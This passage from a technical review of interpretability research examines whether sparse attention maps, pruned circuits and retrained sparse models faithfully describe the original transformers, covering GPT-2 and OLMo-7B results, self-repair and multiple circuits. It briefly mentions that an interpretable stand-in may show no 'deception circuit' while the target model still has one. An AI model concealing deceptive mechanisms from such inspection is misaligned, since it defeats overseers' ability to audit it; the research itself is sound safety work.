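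The effect was smaller in more natural text. Friedman and colleagues trained four-layer models to predict the next character in Java code, then simplified one attention head at a time. The simplified and original models agreed less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. Agreement fell most on predictions that required copying a name from earlier in the text. When the researchers reduced one head from 64 dimensions to 16, agreement on repeated words was 75% in Java and as low as 61% in another language. This head appears to be an induction head, the kind that continues repeated patterns. The gap was smaller for spaces and keywords, which depend more on nearby text.

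The gap didn't appear in every test. Java code with deeper nesting than in training showed no clear gap. A third task involved turning instructions such as "turn thrice" into sequences of commands. It showed no gap when the test used a familiar word in new combinations, and a small one when the test required longer outputs. Friedman and colleagues suggest that simplification does the most damage when a task depends precisely on one feature, and less when several cues point to the same answer.

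These models are far smaller than current language models, and two of the three methods change keys and queries instead of removing links, so the results can't be used to estimate how often sparse maps fail. They do show that a simplified model can closely match the original on familiar inputs but differ greatly on others, where it may do either worse or better. Fitting the simplified model to more varied data might narrow the gap, as the researchers acknowledge, but only for the kinds of input included in that data.

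A pruned model could also match the full model on unfamiliar inputs while using a different mechanism. Lange notes that two systems can multiply any numbers correctly by different methods, which is similar to Olah's example of sorting algorithms. Testing on new inputs can show that the pruned model is unfaithful to the full model, but confirming that it is faithful also requires looking inside the full model.

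### Later results from pruned models

More recently, researchers have also asked whether the original mechanism survives when engineers prune a model to save memory rather than to explain how it works.

Faumi (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, pruned GPT-2 and examined the effect on the circuit that Wang and colleagues had traced for the Mary-and-John sentences. In one condition, Faumi removed the 30% of MLP neurons with the smallest weights and left every attention head in place, including all 26 in the circuit. But the Name Mover Heads, which normally raise the score of the right name, now lowered it. The model chose correctly in 17.7% of cases, well below the 50% that guessing between two names would give.

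This model gives wrong answers, so it isn't a case of pruning preserving the behaviour through a different mechanism. Pruning the MLPs changed the input to the heads, which was enough to reverse their effect even though their own weights hadn't changed. So even if a sparse map lists the same heads as the full model's circuit, those heads may now have the opposite effect.

A general measure of performance would not have revealed the reversed heads. The model with those heads had a perplexity of 74.6, which is better than the 140.1 that resulted from removing heads at random (lower is better). Faumi repeated the experiment on a different circuit, one for comparing numbers, and found that the most important type of component depends on the circuit, so MLP pruning won't always be the main danger.

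Zhang's results are more encouraging about circuits found by an optimiser, at least with the safeguards described above. Zhang extracted a circuit for each of 100 image classes from a vision transformer, a model that applies attention to patches of an image. These circuits agreed with the model's decisions on about 90% of test images, against at most 68% for random sets of nodes of the same size. Zhang then removed 70% of the model's weights, which reduced its accuracy. Restoring weights inside a class's original circuit undid most of the damage to that class, far more than restoring the same number elsewhere. This test doesn't use the optimiser's objective, so it gives separate evidence that the model relies on these circuits, though it doesn't show that each node keeps its role.

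The same study found that pruning a trained model doesn't make its decisions simpler. After pruning and further training, circuits contained many fewer weights, but only because the whole model had fewer weights. They had slightly more nodes than the dense model's circuits, which averaged 15% of all nodes. Gao and colleagues found much smaller circuits, but their language models had sparse weights during training, whereas Zhang removed weights afterwards.

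Other researchers are trying to avoid parts of the procedure that caused trouble. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, rewrite the weights of an existing dense model as products of sparse matrices, so they don't have to train a separate sparse model and then argue that it resembles the original. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, keep the sparse models but study single parameters. They point out that the usual methods examine a component only on inputs related to one behaviour. That restriction allowed the bad rule for pronouns to pass as an explanation.

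## Does a model retrained for sparse attention still work like the original?

With a mask or a circuit, the rest of the model can't adjust to what the analyst removes. Retraining lets the model adapt to having few attention links. The remaining links then carry all the values that pass between tokens, so the analyst no longer has to guess what the dropped links contributed. But the adaptation may change how the model works.

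*Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025; later revised as *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention*) describes two toy models that add two-digit numbers. One has diffuse attention, and the other was trained with a penalty on open links. Both get the sums right. In the penalized model's first layer, each digit of the answer attends to the digits it has to add. In the next layer, it attends to the carry, but only when there is one. These patterns show one way to add, but they shouldn't be read as a description of the diffuse model, because the two learned separately. A retrained language model is a harder case because it starts from the original's parameters.

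### Gates on the links

The method comes from SPARTAN (2025), a transformer that predicts how objects in an environment will behave. Every attention link gets a gate, which is either open (1) or closed (0). The model draws each gate at random, with a probability that depends on the query and the key:

$$A_{t,s} \sim \text{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_t \cdot k_s)\big), \qquad o_t = \sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\, a_{t,s}\, v_s$$

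The function σ turns any number into a probability. If the product of query and key is 3, the gate opens 95% of the time, and if it is −3, the gate opens 5% of the time. The expected number of open links is the sum of these probabilities, and training makes it as small as possible while keeping the prediction loss at or below a target τ:

$$\min \sum_{\text{all links}} \sigma(q_t \cdot k_s) \quad \text{such that} \quad \text{loss} \le \tau$$

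Training minimises the number of links plus λ × (loss − τ), where τ is the target loss, and adjusts λ as it goes. λ rises when the loss is above the target, which gives prediction more weight, and falls when the loss is below it, which gives closing links more weight. OLMo-7B, an open language model, had a sudden jump in loss about a quarter of the way through its retraining, and the pressure to close links eased automatically until the model recovered.

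The revised version of the method adds a distillation loss, which penalises the retrained model when its predicted probabilities differ from the original's. This discourages the model from reaching the same average loss with different predictions. But the distillation loss compares only outputs, so the two models could still compute them in different ways.

The gates also depend on the actual value of each query-key product, while ordinary softmax weights depend only on the differences between products for the same query. Adding 100 to every product for one query would leave the original model's attention unchanged but open nearly every gate in the retrained model. The original was therefore never trained to make these values meaningful on their own, and retraining has to do this. From the first step of retraining, a link with a negative product is more likely to be closed than open, whatever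 its attention weight. Draye and colleagues report that the models recover quickly from this initial disruption.

A closed gate also doesn't remove all of a token's influence. It blocks the token's value, but the softmax still includes every token, so the blocked token's key affects the weights of the open links. Suppose a GPT-2 head reads a 64-token text, and the last token's query has a dot product of 5 with one token's key and −5 with each of the other 63. The head will almost certainly open the first link, but the softmax gives it a weight of only about 0.05, because the other 63 tokens make up most of the softmax total. If their dot products were −20 instead, the gates would be much the same, but the open link's weight would be 0.27. The head's output would be five times as large, and a map of open links wouldn't show why.

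Draye and colleagues don't report how large this effect is in their models. It may be small if the products are far from zero. Their analysis of how features influence one another holds attention weights fixed, so it assigns closed links exactly zero influence and would miss the effect.

### What retraining achieves

| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Text length in retraining | 64 tokens | 512 tokens |
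| Original's loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Open links | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Open links per token in each head | 0.07 | 1.1 |
| Training time on one H100 graphics card | 7 days | 14 days |

The per-token figures follow from the percentages, assuming the percentages count only links a token can use, to itself or to earlier tokens. On average, a GPT-2 head opens a link for only one token in 14, and many heads are almost completely off. Keeping only each token's strongest link in every head would leave far more links open.

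The targets allow a small loss of quality. A 0.02 increase in cross-entropy lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct next token by about 2%, and a 0.04 increase lowers it by about 4%. The retrained OLMo-7B's benchmark scores also stay close to the original's.

These texts are short, but a preliminary test suggests that the method can work on longer ones. Draye and colleagues retrained Llama 3.2 1B with a context of 8,192 tokens, leaving about 0.4% of links open, and gave an ordinary version the same further training. In a needle-in-a-haystack test, the sparse version scored 0.919 and the ordinary one 0.918. On a similar passkey-retrieval task, the scores were 0.922 and 0.925.

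The sparse models also have smaller circuits. To find them, Draye and colleagues rank a model's heads by activation patching, keep only the highest-ranked ones, and count how many they need to reproduce 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. On a task where GPT-2 must copy a repeated sequence, the sparse model needs 9 heads and the original 61. The sparse model's heads also have cleaner attention patterns, with each token attending to one earlier position at a fixed distance.

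Other tasks included the Mary-and-John sentences and completing "from the year 1363 to 13" with a number above 63. Across all tasks, the sparse models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections. Some of this reduction follows from the gates, since a head with no open links passes nothing on and can't belong to a circuit. In the paper's first version, the comparison also froze unselected heads at their average in the original model but at zero in the sparse one. Each choice may suit its model, but the two counts then come from slightly different tests.

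The clearest example is the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", which GPT-2 should complete with "small". Draye and colleagues traced the attention links that carry the influence of features related to "large" to the final prediction. In the sparse model, five heads carry 80% of that influence, all attending from the last token to "large". In the original, the same share takes more than forty heads. They could also explain why the five links form. The keys reflect features for both "large" and "opposite", while the queries mainly reflect features for text inside quotation marks or brackets.

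To find these features, they used cross-layer transcoders, which replace the MLPs with a sparse approximation. The same kind of replacement learned unfaithful shortcuts in the toy model from the first section. The map therefore describes an approximation of a retrained model. Even if the approximation is good, the analyst still needs evidence that the retrained model resembles the original.

### How much of the original survives

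Draye and colleagues separately ranked the heads of the sparse and original GPT-2 by importance on the Mary-and-John and year tasks. About 40–50% of the top *k* heads were the same in both models.

Whether this overlap is large depends on *k*, which the paper doesn't give. GPT-2 has 144 heads, so if both lists were random, each head in one list would have a *k*/144 chance of being in the other.

| Heads in each list (*k*) | Overlap expected by chance |
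|---|---|
| 10 | 7% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 40 | 28% |
| 61 | 42% |
| 72 | 50% |

If *k* was 10, an overlap of 40% means four shared heads, while two random lists would share 0.7 on average. Random lists would share four or more only about once in 500 tries, so this would be good evidence that retraining preserved part of the original circuit. If *k* was about 60, an overlap of 40–50% would be close to the average for random lists.

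Choosing one *k* that suits both models is also hard. On the copying task, a list of nine heads would cover most of the sparse circuit but only a small part of the original one. A list of 61 would cover the original circuit, but 52 of the sparse model's entries would be heads that hardly matter, and their order may be mostly noise. A better measure would be the share of total head importance in the original model that belongs to the heads in the sparse circuit.

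Even a small *k* could have another explanation, since some heads may matter for almost any task because of their layer or because they affect everything downstream. Comparing the sparse model's heads for one task with the original model's heads for an unrelated task would show how much overlap to expect from such heads alone.

Draye and colleagues also compared individual links. For each head in the sparse model, they counted the open links and took the same number of links with the highest attention weights from the corresponding head in the original. Across 300 texts, 5–10% of the links matched, compared with 2–5% when they paired heads at random. So corresponding heads have more in common than randomly paired ones, but at least 90% of the sparse head's open links are not among the original head's strongest.

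Attention sinks may explain some of the mismatch. In the original GPT-2, the share of attention on the first token rises after the early layers and stays high. In the sparse version, it drops sharply after the third layer and is about zero from the sixth layer on. This is likely because a head in the sparse version can close all its gates and output nothing, so it no longer has to put unused weight on the first token. The original's strongest links therefore include many links to the first token that the sparse model doesn't need. If these links carry little information, the two models may share more of their important links than the comparison suggests. Ranking the original's links by weight times value size, or leaving out the first token, would help test this.

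Both measures also fail to test whether a head or link plays the same role in both models, because it may matter in both but do different things in each. Testing this would require comparing what the heads write to the residual stream in each model and what happens when researchers change that output.

Draye and colleagues say they want retraining to reorganise the computation into simpler pathways, so differences between the original and retrained models' circuits are "not a failure mode". They don't claim that retraining preserves the original's mechanism. In their view, ordinary models often spread a behaviour over too many parts for a person to follow, and the solution is to build a model that doesn't. They also warn that sparse circuits don't completely explain a model's behaviour.

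This is a reasonable goal, and the paper's overlap figures support the view that the computation changed. But its first version also describes sparsity as a tool for "surfacing the minimal functional backbone" of model behaviour. "Surfacing" suggests that the sparse circuit was already present in the original model, which the overlap figures don't support.

### Is most attention redundant?

According to the abstract of the paper's first version, much of attention's computation is redundant, since attention can become so much sparser without a loss of performance. Barez and colleagues, including Draye, similarly suggest in their survey that many attention patterns may be "redundant noise".

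The claim that most attention links are unnecessary can mean two things. It can mean that some set of parameters can do the task with fewer links. The retrained models are strong evidence for this, at least on the texts and benchmarks researchers tested. It can also mean that the original model, with its own parameters, doesn't need most of its links. To test that, researchers have to remove links without retraining.

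In the first version, Draye and colleagues kept only the strongest links in each head of the original models and set the other weights to zero, and performance fell considerably. They concluded that the original models spread information over many links. If so, the models use those links and can do without them only after learning another way to do the same thing.

For example, the Relay model from the first section no longer needs B's link after retraining, but the original would break without it.

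The pruning test keeps the links with the largest attention weights, but in many GPT-2 heads the strongest link goes to the sink. A mask that chose links by contribution might reach the same loss with far fewer of them. The drop in performance therefore shows that pruning by weight does damage, but not how many links the original model needs.

Retraining may also have moved some computation from the attention heads into the MLPs, since it changed all of GPT-2's parameters and adjusted both the MLPs and the attention layers in OLMo-7B. An MLP might now compute something that several heads used to supply, and counting attention links wouldn't reveal this. As a control, researchers could give GPT-2 the same amount of further training without gates. This would show how much its important heads change anyway, and so how much of the reorganisation is due to sparsity.

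### Using the sparse model itself

The mismatch matters most when someone relies on the sparse model to judge the original. Barez and colleagues give the example of researchers who find no "deception circuit" in an interpretable stand-in, although the target model may still have one.

One solution is to deploy the sparse model in place of the original. Its map then describes the model people use, so it no longer matters whether the original worked the same way. Draye and colleagues' results make this plausible for models of up to 7 billion parameters, with a small increase in loss. But developers would have to repeat their safety tests, because a similar average loss doesn't guarantee similar behaviour on rare or sensitive prompts.

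They would also gain little besides the clearer map. The model must compute the query-key product for every possible link before it can determine which gates to open. Draye and colleagues' implementation is much faster than a naive one, but still slightly slower than ordinary attention with FlashAttention.

Some developers already use sparse attention because it reduces the computation needed to process long texts. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model with sparse attention from the start in *Native Sparse Attention* (2025). Each token attends to earlier text in three ways: through compressed summaries of all blocks, full access to a few high-scoring blocks, and a window of recent tokens. In DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025), a small scoring module picks up to 2,048 earlier tokens for each new token, and the main attention uses only those. DeepSeek added this module to an existing dense model and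 then trained the model further, so V3.2 is a converted model, like Draye and colleagues' GPT-2.

In these models, the mask is part of the computation. If V3.2 doesn't select an earlier token in some layer, the new token can't read the earlier token's value in that layer. This part of the exclusion claim is true by design, whereas an analyst who masks a dense model has to establish it by experiment.

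But the mask still leaves much of the model unexplained:

- A selected token may matter very little. V3.2 computes ordinary attention weights over the tokens it selects, so most of the 2,048 can have weights near zero. The mask shows what the model could read, and establishing what it relied on still takes an ablation.
- An unselected token can affect the result. The scoring module compares all the earlier tokens, so changing one can push another out of the selection. Its information can also arrive through a selected token that read it in an earlier layer. In *Native Sparse Attention*, the compressed summaries provide a further route, which a map of the selected blocks would omit.
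- The mask doesn't say what a link carries or why the model selected it.

The maps are also much larger than Draye and colleagues'. In a text of 100,000 tokens, the 2,048 selected tokens are only about 2% of the earlier ones, but still far too many for a person to examine at every step. DeepSeek designed the sparsity to save computation, so it had no reason to make the maps small enough for a person to follow.

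### Translating between a sparse and a dense model

If the dense model has to stay in use, researchers can instead train the sparse model to correspond to it layer by layer. Gao and colleagues tried this with their weight-sparse models, training a sparse model alongside bridges that convert an existing dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. There is a bridge before every attention layer and every MLP. Each bridge uses a linear map in both directions, and in one direction it then keeps only the largest values.

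Training combines four aims:

- The sparse model should predict text well.
- Each bridge should translate accurately, so that the sparse activations can be calculated from the dense ones and vice versa.
- If the dense model processes a text up to some layer and the sparse model takes over from there, the output should match the dense model's.
- The same should hold if the sparse model goes first and the dense model finishes.

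The third aim has this form, where $h_i$ is the dense model's residual stream at point *i*, $f_i$ is the bridge there, and $S_{\ge i}$ is the rest of the sparse model:

$$\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,y_{\text{dense}}\ \|\ S_{\ge i}(f_i(h_i))\,\big]$$

Training with switches between the two models is much more demanding than training only to match the final output. Suppose the dense model detects the type of an opening quotation mark in its first layer and copies it to the last token in its third, while the sparse model does both in its fourth. The outputs could agree on every text. But if the sparse model took over after the dense model's third layer, its later layers would read from the wrong place, because the dense model would already have moved the information to the last token. Switching during training pushes the two models to do the same things at the same depth.

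The models may still compute differently between two bridges. An attention layer in one could use different links from the same layer in the other, as long as their effects on the residual stream are equivalent. The training also covers only runs that switch between the models once. In a four-layer model with eight attention and MLP steps, there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to choose which model performs each step. Gao and colleagues say they would ideally train on all these combinations, and treat single switches as a first approximation.

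They tested the bridges by changing a feature in the sparse model and checking whether the corresponding change in the dense model had the expected effect. For the quotation-mark task, they proceeded as follows:

1. Prune the sparse model to find its circuit for the task.
2. Choose a channel that matters in the circuit and seems to represent the type of quotation mark.
3. Measure how that channel's activation differs between a prompt with a single quotation mark and one with a double mark.
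4. Use the bridge to translate the difference into a change in the dense model's activations, and add it while the dense model reads the prompt with the double mark.

The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark, and the effect grew with the size of the change. In the second test, the code ended in "return True", which should be followed by a new line. The researchers changed a channel that seemed to show whether the line began with a word such as "if" or "while" and so needed a colon at the end. The dense model's probability of a colon rose, though less steeply. Gao and colleagues describe both results as consistent with at least partial success.

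These tests intervene in the dense model, whereas none of Draye and colleagues' comparisons intervene in both models at once. They show that a direction found with the sparse model's help can control the dense model's output. But pushing a model in some direction can change its answer even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. To show that the dense model relies on the direction, researchers would need to remove the natural variation along it and check that the model stops distinguishing the two kinds of prompt. They could also use the sparse circuit to predict an unexpected failure in the dense model. Gao and colleagues made this kind of prediction for nested lists, but within a single sparse model.

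Bridges also don't guarantee that a circuit is right. They connect the dense model to the whole sparse model, but the circuit comes from pruning the sparse model afterwards. The false pronoun rule and the nodes that changed meaning in the replication arose during pruning. A circuit describes the dense model faithfully only if both the bridges and the pruning are sound.

Gao and colleagues call their results on existing models preliminary. They report two tasks, using the same small dense model for both but a different bridged sparse model for each, and they chose the channels by hand. As further evidence that sparse and dense models may work alike, they note that both kinds tend to have high losses on the same tokens. The correlation between their losses on individual tokens is 0.93, compared with 0.94 between two dense models that started from different random values. But this compares only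 the models' outputs, and models that work differently could still have similar losses if some tokens are hard to predict by any method.

The other obstacle is that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues therefore don't expect to build a sparse counterpart of a leading model. They propose instead to train bridged models on narrow but important kinds of text, such as text in which a model refuses a request or deceives someone. Yan and colleagues give the extra computation and a possible loss of fidelity as reasons to work with the dense model's own weights.

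The replication's author has also published code for training bridges. One model trained with it, *ss_bridges_d1024_f0.015625*, pairs a two-layer sparse transformer with a dense one and was trained on three billion tokens of children's stories. The replication post, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, doesn't report any tests of the bridges.

The same idea should be easier to apply to Draye and colleagues' models. A model retrained from the original's parameters starts with the same residual stream, so simple bridges might be enough if retraining hasn't changed the stream too much. Researchers could replace one layer of the original GPT-2 with the corresponding sparse layer and see whether the rest of the model still works. If it does, the two layers do roughly the same job, even if they use different links.

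## Is the full computation sparse, and does it have only one sparse map?

Draye and colleagues' retrained GPT-2 shows that a model can learn to work with very few attention links, but not whether the original model needed the rest. When pruning succeeds without retraining, the dropped links may have done nothing, or something that the remaining links can also do. In the second case, another search could keep links that the first one dropped and produce an equally good map.

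Suppose two heads, A and B, work like the Twins in the first section. Each adds 3 to the right answer's score, which is otherwise 0. The wrong answer scores 2, so either head alone is enough to put the right answer ahead.

| Active heads | Right answer's score | Model's answer | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6 | Right | 98% |
| A only | 3 | Right | 73% |
| B only | 3 | Right | 73% |
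| Neither | 0 | Wrong | 12% |

When two heads each supply half the score and either alone is enough to give the right answer, a search for the smallest set of heads that gives that answer will keep only one of them, chosen by chance. The resulting map wrongly excludes the other. If the map must also match the model's probabilities, the search has to keep both.

The number of possible maps grows quickly with the number of heads. If ten heads each add 1, any three of them are enough, which gives 120 different maps of three heads. Some pairs of these maps have no heads in common.

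### Self-repair

In this example, B adds 3 whether or not A is present. In real models, removing one part often changes what the others do, as Wang and colleagues saw with the Name Mover Heads. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found the same in whole layers. They measured how much each layer contributed directly to the score of the model's preferred next token, before and after replacing one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts. Another layer often compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts during training and so might cause a model to develop backups.

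Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested individual heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of text. If a head directly adds 1 to a token's score, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.4, the rest of the model has made up for the other 0.6. The model partly made up for the loss of many heads in the later layers. Some of these were in the last layer, where no later head or MLP could compensate, but the final normalisation comes after that layer and can magnify whatever remains.

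*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) returned to the Mary-and-John sentences to examine what the compensating parts do before the ablation. Removing the three main Name Mover Heads changed the margin between the names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, but removing the eight known backup heads as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' separate effects.

Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look the same as an irrelevant part on every score taken from the intact model. They therefore rank each head by how much its importance grows when the main heads are gone:

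$$\text{growth}(u) = \text{effect of removing } u \text{ after the main heads} - \text{effect of removing } u \text{ alone}$$

This picked out the eight backups with a score of 0.94, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. Removing other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage gave a score of only 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of the original three heads, not to damage in general.

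Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such parts don't switch on at all. Instead of deleting a signal, they varied its strength, λ, from its normal value (1) through zero to its opposite (−1). They did this in four language models that had to judge whether statements were true or false. The contribution of a later part *r* followed a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

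A part with negative γ pushes against the signal, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight. A hypothetical counterweight with own = 3 and γ = −3 contributes 0 in the intact model and 3 when the signal is gone. An ablation would make it look like a dormant backup that has switched on, although its response to the signal never changed. A real switch's contribution would stay flat until the signal fell below some level and then rise.

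Of the 81 parts that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the contributions at two intermediate strengths fairly well. The proportion of counterweights may not hold for other parts, because Ahmad and colleagues chose parts whose output favoured or suppressed words about truth and falsity. On the Mary-and-John circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

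Whether a sparse map can correctly leave out a part depends on what that part was doing before pruning. If it was dormant, a map without it can still be right about the undisturbed model. But if own were 1 instead of 3, the same counterweight would contribute −2 in the intact model. Dropping it would raise the right answer's score, and the map would be wrong to exclude it, because it lowers that score in the full model.

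### How much of a model does one prediction need?

Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse or Dense?*, measured how much of a model has to stay in place to reproduce its output. They treated the model as a network of connections, each of which adds a vector to a token's residual stream. Every attention link is one connection. Others run through the MLPs or carry a token's vector forward unchanged. A connection's importance is the size of its vector, calculated as the sum of its entries' absolute values. To trace a prediction, they:

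1. start at the vector that produces the prediction;
2. keep each incoming connection whose importance reaches a threshold;
3. move back to where those connections come from and repeat until they reach the input;
4. set all other connections to zero and compare the output with the full model's.

They measured the error as the total variation distance between the two sets of probabilities, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. In the two-head example, dropping one head gives an error of 0.25 even though the answer is still right. If ε(*s*) is the error with a share *s* of the connections in place, the density of the computation is the area under the error curve:

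$$\rho = \int_0^1 \varepsilon(s)\,ds$$

The density would be 0.05 if the error fell in a straight line from 1 to 0 over the first 10% of connections, and 0.5 if it fell in a straight line over all of them.

Kervadec and colleagues traced 13 models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters on 5,000 Wikipedia fragments of about 20 words each. In every model, the error fell roughly linearly as the trace grew, so no small core accounted for most of the output. OLMo2-7B could generally still produce its most likely next token with about 30% of its connections, but it could not reproduce the rest of its probabilities. A map can therefore be much smaller if it only has to preserve the top token and not the model's uncertainty.

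Density also varied with the input. Some fragments needed only a small trace, while one about the history of mathematics in social science had a density of 0.8. Different models tended to be dense on the same inputs, with an average rank correlation of 0.48 between pairs. Predicting rare words took more of the model than predicting common ones. In three of the five models tested for this, more preceding text reduced the density.

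The traces show that a certain number of connections is enough, but they don't rule out that fewer would be. Kervadec and colleagues acknowledge that a better method of choosing connections might find lower densities. Their method ranks vectors by size and ignores direction. They also warn that zero ablation may distort the estimate, and that mean ablation might be more accurate.

How sparse a circuit is can depend heavily on the search method. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for vision transformers that found circuits about ten times sparser than those of the best existing method, at similar accuracy. In one model, fewer than 10% of the connections were enough for near-perfect classification. This doesn't contradict the finding of dense computation, because classifying correctly is a looser standard than matching all of a language model's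 probabilities.

### Fewer weights without a simpler computation

Counting connections can also make a model look simpler than it is. In Zhang's study of vision transformers, pruned models had circuits with fewer weights but no fewer nodes. In the study's first version, removing 70% of a model's weights gave circuits with about 2.5 times fewer connections. With the revised method, circuits had about 3 times fewer weights after 70% pruning and 9 times fewer after 90%.

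These reductions are about what one would expect if pruning had not changed the circuits' structure. Removing 70% of all weights at random would shrink any circuit by a factor of 3.3, and removing 90% would shrink it by a factor of 10. The pruned models' circuits contained 24–25% of the remaining weights, slightly more than the 23% in the dense model. Individual neurons also didn't become more specific to one class of image.

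However, much of what pruning removed seems to have been spare capacity, which mattered little until something else failed. Zhang froze a random 10% of each model's nodes at their average values and measured how much of its accuracy the model kept. The dense model kept 76%, the models with 70% of their weights removed kept 50–55%, and those with 90% removed kept 1–2%. A dense model that had received the same further training as some of the pruned ones kept 74%, so the training wasn't the main cause of the pruned models' larger losses. With no nodes frozen, removing 70% of the weights had lowered accuracy on ordinary images only from about 84% to 80%.

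### Different maps of the same task

If a model has spare capacity, a search may find several circuits for one task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for them deliberately. Their connections run between whole heads and MLPs, not between tokens. They ran an optimiser once to find a circuit, then ran it again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. They counted circuits as equally good if they met three conditions:

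- The circuit does the task with all other connections set to zero.
- It contains only a small share of the model's connections.
- The rest of the model, without the circuit, performs at about chance.

Two circuits found in GPT-2 for the Mary-and-John task had 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Both chose the right name every time, but they shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the distinct connections across the two. On eight other task sets, covering grammar and code documentation completion, pairs of circuits had accuracies of 91–100% and overlaps of 5–11%.

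Chen and colleagues describe these overlaps as close to chance. But the Mary-and-John circuits share about twice as many connections as two random sets of the same sizes would (about 46), even though the search penalised overlap.

They conclude that several mechanisms for the task are active in the model during normal use, unlike backups that respond only to damage. Their results give a reason to doubt this. Removing the first circuit from the model leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections in place, yet accuracy falls to 46%. If the second circuit could do the task independently, the model should still succeed. Either the second circuit depends on the 96 connections it shares with the first, or the rest of the model interferes with it.

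The shared connections are a plausible explanation. Across 20 searches with the overlap penalty, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit, but those 11 alone gave over 90% accuracy. Three of them alone gave 86.7%. These three run from the input to the first MLP, from there to the values of one head in the eleventh layer, and from that head to the output. Removing all three from the full model reduced accuracy to 31%, which is worse than guessing between the two names.

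Chen and colleagues found that no single one of these connections is essential, since removing any one from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more. Removing any two lowered accuracy as much as removing all three. If the three formed a simple chain, removing any one should have stopped the signal. The researchers could also find circuits without any of the three when they searched using only sentences with the names in one order. When they treated both orders as one task, they couldn't find a circuit with more than 80% accuracy that avoided the three connections.

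The experiments therefore support a narrower conclusion than the paper's. Most of a circuit's connections can differ between searches, while a small part recurs and matters to the full model. The optimiser may also have built some circuits from parts that don't normally work together. It set dropped connections to zero, as did jacob_drori's 100 pruning runs, some of which found a false rule.

Some of the variety also comes from using targets that are too loose. Chen and colleagues tried another optimiser with two targets. When a circuit only had to choose the right name, the least similar pair overlapped by 6%. When it had to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next token, the lowest overlap was 34%. The stricter target rules out many of the alternatives, just as it makes the search keep both heads in the two-head example.

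But it doesn't rule them all out. Chen and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a large model will have several circuits with similar outputs and little overlap. A model has so many possible sets of connections that some will add up to nearly the same result. If the right answer leads by a clear margin, small differences between their results don't change the answer.

### When different prompts use different circuits

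Circuits can also differ because the model handles the prompts differently. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, separate this from variation that comes from the search method. A common method, EAP-IG, estimates a connection's importance as the input changes in *K* small steps from one prompt to another. It multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the connection's activation *a*. Wu and colleagues instead multiply the gradient at each step by the change in that step:

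$$\text{EAP-IG: } \frac{a_K - a_0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k \qquad\qquad \text{CEAP: } \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1}-a_k)$$

Here $g_k$ is how strongly the output responds to the activation at step *k*. Suppose there are two steps, with $g_1 = 4$ and $g_2 = 0$, and the activation changes only in the second step, from 0 to 1. The output doesn't respond to the activation in that step, so the connection has no effect. CEAP gives the connection a score of 0, but EAP-IG gives it 2.

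Wu and colleagues ran CEAP and EAP-IG on four samples of 1,000 prompts from the same task. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more. Some of the instability in earlier circuits therefore came from noise in the scores and is not evidence that the model has many mechanisms.

Rephrasing the prompts changed the circuits, even with better scoring. When GPT-2 small had to choose between singular and plural verbs, the sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but had almost nothing in common across groups. Wu and colleagues found that circuits also depended on the template in two other tasks and in a second model, Pythia-160M. A circuit averaged over all templates may therefore combine several mechanisms, and the model may never use them all on one prompt.

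Training with sparse weights doesn't clearly solve this. In Gao and colleagues' models, circuits for different templates overlapped more as the weights became sparser, but so did circuits for unrelated tasks. The templates may share a mechanism, or the model may reuse the same few parts for different purposes.

### A search that found no backup

The best evidence against widespread redundancy comes from Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*. They studied whether a model predicts a person or a thing next. "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for a word like "engineer", while "The bridge was flooded by the" calls for a word like "storm". In GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B, they looked for circuits that restored at least 85% of the difference between such prompts. Qwen needed 1.74% of its connections, and the other models needed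 7–13%.

They then cut the 20 highest-ranked connections from the full model by replacing what each carried with its value on the opposite prompt. For comparison, they cut other sets of 20 high-ranked connections. They also removed the whole circuit and searched the rest of the model for another one. The table shows the fraction of the original difference that remained or could be recovered.

| Model | Top 20 cut | Most damaging other 20 cut | Best new circuit after removing the old one |
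|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.014 | 0.712 | 0.0004 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.031 | 0.741 | 0.0002 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.056 | 0.696 | 0.0001 |
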